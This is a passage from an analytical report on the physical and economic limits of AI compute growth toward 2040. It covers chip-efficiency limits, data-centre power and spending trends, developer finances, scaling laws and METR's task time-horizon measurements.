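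In the middle of the ranges, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values and got a distribution centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. This is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

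The estimate applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. It does not cover optical or reversible computers, or chips made with engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes.

The most efficient chip in Epoch's 2024 comparison, Meta's MTIA, performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, or about 0.5 picojoules per operation. The efficiency limit is 140 times higher, which is 7.1 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years from October 2024, chips would reach the limit in 2039, or in 2046 if doubling takes three years.

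| Starting point | Distance from the limit | Doublings left | Date at 2 years per doubling | Date at 3 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA, 16-bit, October 2024 | 140-fold | 7.1 | 2039 | 2046 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 4-bit, January 2025 | 1,600-fold | 10.7 | 2046 | 2057 |

The second row uses the RTX 5090's advertised 4-bit speed, without the doubling for skipped zeros, at its full 575 watts. The card is further from the limit partly because it is a gaming product, and the best data-centre chips do more computation per joule. The rest of the difference arises because Ho and colleagues expect an ideal chip to use 16 times less energy per operation at 4 bits than at 16, whereas existing chips save much less. If designers never achieve that larger saving, the 4-bit limit is too optimistic and the second row's dates are too late.

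The limit is also uncertain. One standard deviation in the distribution is a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings. That uncertainty alone widens the MTIA dates to 2034–2043 at two years per doubling and to 2039–2053 at three. Progress would probably slow before reaching the limit, so the doubling time is unlikely to stay constant until then.

Price-performance can improve for longer than efficiency because chips can also get cheaper to buy, but the cost of electricity eventually limits it. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall 11-fold. If it also used 207 times less energy per operation, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023. At constant electricity prices, that allows 11 doublings of price-performance, which would take until about 2042 at the recent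 rate of one every 1.7 years. The actual limit is lower because chips will not be free.

### Gains that come only once

Part of the recent improvement came from steps that chipmakers can't repeat indefinitely, and lower precision is the clearest example. AI programs once used mostly 32-bit numbers, but developers found that many calculations work with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's 4-bit format trains a large language model 1.9 times as fast as an 8-bit format and triples the peak speed of a finished model. When NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4, scores on most tests fell by about one percentage point. Only two more halvings would reduce 4 bits to 1, and each leaves fewer values to represent what a model has learned.

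In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had helped develop low-precision methods, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that such gains were nearly exhausted. He wrote that the performance of graphics processors per unit of cost had peaked around 2018. Since then, in his account, chipmakers had added one-time features: 16-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster stacked memory, better data transfer within the chip, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thought that any further change of number format would improve either memory use or speed but worsen the other. He expected better arrangement of chips within racks and data centres to keep helping only until 2026 or 2027.

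His physical argument starts from the movement of data. Smaller transistors let a chip do more arithmetic, but data still has to travel from memory to the circuits that use it, and larger memories are slower because their contents are further away. Designers could easily add far more arithmetic circuits to a chip, but most would be left waiting for data. He concluded that AI developers had perhaps one or two more years of scaling left before further improvement became physically infeasible.

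Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case that training runs often use only about 20 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, and finished models often use less than 10 percent. He also noted that existing models had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in this conclusion, but low utilization does leave room for improvement. Even perfect software could raise training utilization from 20 percent to 100 only once, a fivefold gain or 2.3 doublings. Better software would therefore delay a hardware limit by a few years, but Fu's argument does not disprove that one exists.

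Epoch AI's price data more directly contradict Dettmers's claim that price-performance peaked in 2018. Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, and about 3.6 times as much as the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The improvement since the A100 amounts to a doubling roughly every 2.7 years, though part of the gain came from special multiplication circuits, one of the one-time features Dettmers identifies.

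These are theoretical peak speeds, so they do not address his objection about memory. An index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 addresses it better, because it includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include purchases of additional chips, but agent capacity would not have grown faster than arithmetic capacity if memory and links had limited newer systems more than older ones. Dettmers had allowed for improvements at the level of whole racks until 2027, so his prediction that they will then stop has not yet been tested.

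### Stacking, light and reversible circuits

Chipmakers can already build upwards. Toshiba put eight memory chips in one stack in 2007, and Samsung began selling flash memory with vertically stacked cells in 2013. AI chips now sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which shorten the distance data has to travel. Epoch AI found that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped was growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their combined arithmetic performance. Most of that growth came from shipping more chips, but it shows that manufacturers can supply much more bandwidth when customers pay for it. However, stacked memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

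AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of memory on top since 2022. Stacking processors on processors is harder, because arithmetic circuits give off far more heat than memory, and heat from the inner layers has to pass through the outer ones. Stacking reduces the energy needed to move data, but not the energy each transistor uses to switch.

Data centres already use light to carry data between machines through glass fibres, but calculating with light is less advanced. In 2025 Lightmatter reported in Nature that its optical processor had run standard image and language models. It performed about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, which made it somewhat less efficient than an H100. The experiment showed that optical arithmetic can be accurate enough for AI, but did not show that it uses less energy than the best electronic chips.

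Reversible computing could in principle save the most energy, because it avoids erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The heat is released because erasure reduces two possible states to one. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold chip saves.

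Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. One MTIA operation uses enough energy to erase about 170 million bits at that limit. If an ideal 16-bit operation erased only 16 bits, efficiency could still double 23 times, which would take until about 2071 at two years per doubling. Ordinary transistors will stop improving well before that point, because they need extra energy to store bits reliably and send signals through wires.

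A reversible computer avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards, and it recovers most of the electrical energy for reuse. This requires changing voltages more slowly, with careful timing, and redesigning the whole chip. Researchers have built small test circuits that recover some of their energy, but nobody has demonstrated a reversible processor that competes with an AI chip. One might exist by 2040, but there is no trend from which to predict it.

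The ultimate physical limits are too distant to matter much this century. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if it turned all its mass into energy. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to another, which gives a maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A one-kilogram computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 119 doublings to reach that limit, or nearly 240 years at two years per doubling. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman considered a civilization that gathers energy from across the universe. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, such a civilization could only ever collect a finite amount of energy, and they found that Moore's law could continue for at most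 about 600 years.

### What fits within the limits by 2040

Heat and memory bandwidth already constrain chips and will affect every machine built before 2040. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, chips may also reach the efficiency limit of CMOS by then. With slower progress, they would reach it in the 2040s or later. Landauer's limit and more distant limits cannot stop improvement before 2040.

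None of this rules out the hardware in Moravec's forecast. The next table shows how much power different amounts of computing would require at 16-bit precision, both at the MTIA's efficiency and at the CMOS limit.

| Operations per second | Power with the MTIA's efficiency | Power at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, Moravec's brain estimate | 48 watts | 0.3 watts |
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 480 watts | 3.4 watts |
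| 10¹⁷, high end of Carlsmith's range | 48 kilowatts | 340 watts |
| 10²⁶, Kurzweil's $1,000 computer of the mid-2040s | 48 trillion watts | 340 billion watts |

A battery-powered robot could practically run the amount of computing in Carlsmith's middle estimate long before chips reached the limit. Four more doublings of efficiency would cut the power required to 30 watts, which would take eight to twelve years from 2024 at two to three years per doubling. Even at the limit, the high end of his range would put a heavy demand on the robot's battery unless the robot relied on a remote computer.

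Kurzweil's forecast for the mid-2040s is incompatible with ordinary transistors. Even with 4-bit precision and transistors at the CMOS efficiency limit, the $1,000 computer he predicts would need about 21 billion watts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. At Landauer's limit, with only one bit erased per calculation, it would still draw 290 kilowatts. His date therefore depends on reversible computing or another technology that nobody has yet built at a useful scale.

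## Whether money, electricity and chip factories can keep up

At recent rates, the computing power that a fixed sum buys grows by about half each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports much faster growth in the computing power that developers use to train leading language models. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Extending this trend to 2040 assumes that developers will keep finding money, electricity and chips for ever larger training runs.

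### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69-fold | 16 months | About 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 20 months | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 24 months | About 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, while a direct estimate from the same data gives 4.2-fold. The two estimates differ because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. The fivefold rate is higher still because it covers only language models and starts in 2020. Whichever rate is right, faster chips contribute least to the growth. Faster chips alone would make training runs 31 times larger in ten years, whereas fivefold annual growth would make them almost ten million times larger.

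Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and better performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together these increase compute 5.2-fold a year, with spending responsible for about three quarters of the growth. Longer runs count as spending because using chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but even at that rate they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

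Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run today may finish after a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI warns that growth in run length could end around 2027. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.3-fold unless developers added chips faster.

Leading developers' computing power can also grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if they take a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their use grew fivefold a year while the computing power of newly sold chips kept growing 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and they would need the entire supply by 2027 or 2028. The computing power used in a single training run could keep growing a little longer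 if each company gave the run more of its chips, but that too would reach a limit.

### Spending compared with the world economy

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet provide much of the money for new computing power. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending for the year, mainly on chips and data centres, at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. By the end of October the plans came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

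The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Starting from $730 billion, the middle of the companies' current range, the time until their spending equals that output is:

years = log(126,300 ÷ 730) ÷ log(1.77) ≈ 9

World output also grows, by about 4.6 percent a year in dollars before adjusting for inflation, but this delays the crossing by less than a year. The next table extends both trends, using the IMF's projections up to 2031 and the same growth rate after that.

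| Year | Spending at 77% growth | World output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $126 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $132 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $145 trillion | 2.8% |
| 2031 | $12.7 trillion | $158 trillion | 8% |
| 2033 | $40 trillion | $174 trillion | 23% |
| 2036 | $220 trillion | $199 trillion | 111% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, so by 2033 four companies would need nearly all of that investment. Slower growth in their spending would only delay the problem. At 50 percent a year, their spending would equal 2026 world output after 13 years, and at 30 percent, after 20.

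Analysts already expect spending to grow more slowly. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that covers the same four companies, it is an increase of about 59 percent.

Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, training compute can grow only through better chips and a slightly larger budget each year. Epoch AI adjusts its price-performance figures for inflation, so the budget's growth should also be measured in real terms. The IMF puts real economic growth at 3.1 percent a year in both 2026 and 2031. How fast training compute then grows depends on which of the earlier measured rates of chip progress continues.

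| Assumption | Growth per year | Time for a 10,000-fold increase | Increase from 2030 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5-fold | 6 years | 10 million-fold |
| Recent trend, but runs stop getting longer | 3.3-fold | 8 years | 140,000-fold |
| Spending follows the economy, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | 1.54-fold | 21 years | 73-fold |
| The same, doubling every 2.1 years | 1.43-fold | 26 years | 37-fold |
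| The same, doubling every 2.7 years | 1.33-fold | 32 years | 18-fold |

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050, which agrees with the 21 years in the table. A forecast for 2040 that relies on another 10,000-fold increase during the 2030s therefore also relies on spending continuing to grow faster than the economy for most of that decade. These figures don't show how much capability would be lost if compute grew more slowly.

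### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity accounts for 2 to 6 percent of the cost of training a leading model, according to Fattorini and colleagues. If electricity prices doubled, training would cost at most 6 percent more. Developers have more trouble getting enough power to one place than paying for it.

PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that Epoch AI made in April 2025. If the trend in AI supercomputers continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably find the chips and the money, but it was less sure about the power, since no existing industrial site uses that much. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, estimated that the largest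 training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to the Longterm Wiki.

The largest AI data centres of 2026 each draw nearly one gigawatt. For the largest site to draw 9 gigawatts by June 2030, the record power draw would have to double about every 14 months. Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means its power draw doubles about every ten months if chips become 40 percent more efficient each year.

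The same trend can't last until 2040. A single one-gigawatt site growing at that rate would reach the average electricity use of the United States, roughly 480 gigawatts, in about seven years.

The wait for a grid connection can be longer than construction. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Data-centre owners can avoid some of the delay by installing gas turbines on site or splitting a training run across several sites. These measures help a company build its next few data centres, but a hundredfold expansion would still need a corresponding increase in power plants, turbines and transformers.

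### Memory, packaging and chip factories

The supply of AI chips also depends on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which were the bottlenecks in 2025. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this memory in large quantities.

If the total computing power of chips sold rises 2.5-fold a year and new chips are 1.41 times faster each year, the number of chips sold rises roughly 1.8-fold a year. Packaging output has to grow at the same rate, which would be about a 300-fold increase over ten years. Memory output has to grow faster than that if each new chip carries more memory.

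Chip production is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. But supply has not caught up with demand. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The factories that make the processors cost more with each generation. Rock's law is a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 2024 TSMC expected to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. If Rock's law held from then on, one factory would cost about $350 billion in 2040, nearly half of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. The industry might be able to pay for such factories if AI spending stayed high, but very few companies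 could afford one, and misjudging demand could ruin them.

Factories also take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. A factory that has to supply chips in 2030 must therefore be under construction by about 2026, before anyone knows how large demand will be.

Better chips need more research as well as more expensive factories. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) calculated the effective number of researchers improving chips by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling every two years. The number needed had doubled about every ten years, and if that continued, it would be about six times higher in 2040 than in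 2014.

The figure of 18 is approximate, because a chipmaker's research budget also pays for work that does not make transistors smaller. It still shows that the steady doubling of the past depended partly on steadily rising research effort. AI programs may take over some of this research, but a forecaster who relies on them to keep chips improving is assuming some of the capability that the better chips were supposed to produce.

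### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The most detailed study of these bottlenecks is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time. By comparison, mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year at its peak in the 1980s, and solar power installation grew 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010.

The study covers four possible limits: electricity, chip production, the supply of training data, and a "latency wall". The latency wall arises because a training run has many steps that must happen in order, and chips need time to exchange results at each step. Beyond some point, adding chips no longer makes a run finish sooner.

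Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. This is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The Decoder reports that electricity and chip production were the biggest obstacles. The conclusion covers technical feasibility, not whether a company would want to pay for such a run.

Progress since then fits the forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although developers often keep such figures secret and may have done larger runs. The target is 400 times higher, so training compute has to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach it by the end of 2030, which is slower than the recent trend.

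The hardware leaves less room. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If a run lasts 180 days and uses 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, it needs:

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400) ≈ 32 million H100s

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Reaching 32 million would take 4.4 doublings. If capacity doubles every seven months, a single site would be big enough by mid-2029, and the run could end that year.

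Current building plans suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months since November 2026. At that rate, a site with the capacity of 32 million H100s would open near the end of 2030, and the run would finish in 2031. Using only 20 percent of the chips' speed would double the number needed and delay the run by another 7 to 11 months. Using lower-precision arithmetic or spreading the run over several sites would make it earlier. The 2030 forecast is still plausible, but it depends on almost everything going to plan.

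### Whether AI can pay for its own growth

A lack of money need not stop the expansion if AI earns enough to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Leading developers were planning data centres that cost far more than their own profits could cover, but other companies and investors were willing to provide the money.

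Anthropic's accounts give the best recent evidence, because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from about 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

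Even 47 percent a quarter would be more than fourfold growth in a year. But costs also rose, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) also reported this reversal in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60 percent of its revenue.

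The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue grows many times over. Epoch AI describes the natural expectation that revenue growth will slow from tripling or quadrupling each year to doubling, then to 50 percent, then to 20 to 30 percent as the companies approach the size of the world's largest.

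The larger technology companies have more revenue, but their investment is growing faster than their cash from operations. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Investment had risen 93 percent in a year, while cash from operations had risen 24 percent.

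Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Four technology companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion.

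Technology companies earn some of the return on their AI spending from cloud computing, which means renting computers to other businesses. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion and Amazon Web Services' revenue rose 39 percent to $46 billion. Together they took in about $28 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $114 billion more per year at that rate.

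Alphabet and Amazon plan to invest about $420 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, this investment has to earn about $111 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The increase in cloud revenue is about as large, but that is before those costs are subtracted. The comparison is rough because buildings last longer than five years, some of the equipment serves Google's search business and Amazon's shop, and much of today's revenue comes from equipment bought earlier.

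Adding up the revenue of AI developers and cloud companies also overstates how much AI earns. Anthropic rents computers from Google and Amazon, so a dollar that a customer pays for Claude can be counted in Anthropic's revenue and again in theirs. When Anthropic pays them with investors' money, cloud revenue rises although no final customer has paid.

AI might also enlarge the economy, making more money available to invest. In October 2026, the IMF modelled a scenario of high returns on AI investment, in which world output in 2029 is 0.6 percent higher than in its main forecast, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper. The increase is about $870 billion, compared with the $4 trillion the four companies would spend that year at 77 percent growth.

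If AI disappoints, the same investment becomes a danger. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) describes another IMF scenario in which American shares fall by 20 percent and world growth falls by 1.1 percent by 2028.

The IMF's scenarios treat AI as a tool that raises productivity. They don't cover an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, which might grow much faster. Present revenue doesn't rule out such growth, but the growth could pay for compute in the early 2030s only if much of the work had already been automated by then.

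### Signs of a slowdown

Several published figures would show a slowdown well before 2040.

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | About $730 billion in 2026 | Spending for 2027 well below $1.3 trillion |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold growth a year | Growth near 1.5-fold, which better chips alone could provide |
| Largest data centre | Capacity doubles every 7 months | Doubling takes a year or more, or Hyperion is late |
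| Anthropic's revenue | Up 47% in the third quarter | Growth below 41% a quarter while its compute spending still quadruples each year |
| Cash left after investment at Google, Meta and Amazon | Minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter | Larger deficits, and lenders that demand higher interest or refuse |

One quarter of low spending is weak evidence of a slowdown, because spending jumps when a new generation of chips goes on sale. Plans, in turn, can overstate future spending. SpaceX intends to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua, but it could cancel or postpone that increase if credit tightens or equipment doesn't arrive.

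Prices help to distinguish a lack of money from a lack of chips. Memory prices and AI chip rents rise when buyers want more than factories can make. If money runs short instead, rents fall and new data centres stand partly empty. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to process them, so supply was still a tighter limit than money.

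## How much capability additional computing buys

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a language model's guesses about text, but they find it much harder to predict what the model will be able to do. The forecast for 2040 depends on those abilities, because machines need particular skills to run mines and chip factories.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, many billions of times. Its error on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. An average error of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

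A scaling law is a formula that links this error to training compute. Researchers fit it to many runs of different sizes, and it usually has the form of a power law:

error = constant × compute^(−exponent)

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). An error of 2.0 falls to 1.78, and the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 14 to 17 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times (2²⁰) the compute. At the recent growth of fivefold a year, that would take almost nine years. If spending could grow only as fast as the economy, compute might grow 1.54-fold a year, and halving the error would take 32 years.

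In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their formula has a separate term for each:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The 1.69 is a floor on the model's prediction error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's group tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, an older and larger model.

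| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and was cheaper to run. It took about a sixth more compute to train, which by the formula explains only a small part of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from dividing the compute better between model size and the amount of training text.

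In a well-balanced run, ten times the compute cuts the part of the error above the floor of 1.69 by about 30 percent. More compute cannot remove the rest, so Chinchilla's total error would fall by only 4 percent, from 1.94 to 1.86. It therefore matters whether a percentage quoted from a scaling law refers to the whole error or only to the part that more compute can remove.

### Why a lower error does not say which tasks become possible

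The average error covers every token in a text, and most tokens are ordinary words. Whether a model can repair a program may depend on a few tokens where one mistake ruins the result, and those tokens hardly affect the average.

Small improvements in accuracy at each step also greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, it completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it completes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it completes 90 percent. To predict when a model will become reliable at such a task, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the task has and whether the model can notice and correct its own mistakes, and a scaling law includes neither.

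According to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published the history of its models' perplexity, another way to express the same prediction error, and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity would show how quickly prediction improves, but researchers would still need separate tests to find out what a new model can do.

### Training by reinforcement and longer answers

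The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe training on existing text. Developers have since added two other uses of compute, which became prominent with OpenAI's "reasoning model" o1 in 2024.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check a solution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

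Reasoning models also use more compute while they answer, because they write out intermediate steps first. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer uses about 100 times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. A user can get better results from a finished model by paying for more intermediate steps, and a forecast based only on training compute leaves out this improvement.

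### METR's time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, directly measures which tasks models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has assembled more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

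A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or programs could divide them up.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the values up to Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the chart. The latest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

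| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew about 600-fold in three and a half years, counting a working week as 40 hours. It therefore doubled about every four and a half months. At recent rates, training compute grows about 280-fold over the same period, and the price-performance of chips grows about fourfold. Capability on METR's tasks has therefore grown much faster than the hardware trend behind Moravec's forecast.

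METR's doubling times vary with the period and the tasks. Its first paper found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. METR thought the difficulty of the new tasks was distributed slightly differently.

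Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Faisal gives the resulting doubling time as 3.6 months.

An independent reanalysis supports METR's trend more than its individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose times would make those tasks look too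 short. Correcting for this could change the doubling time.

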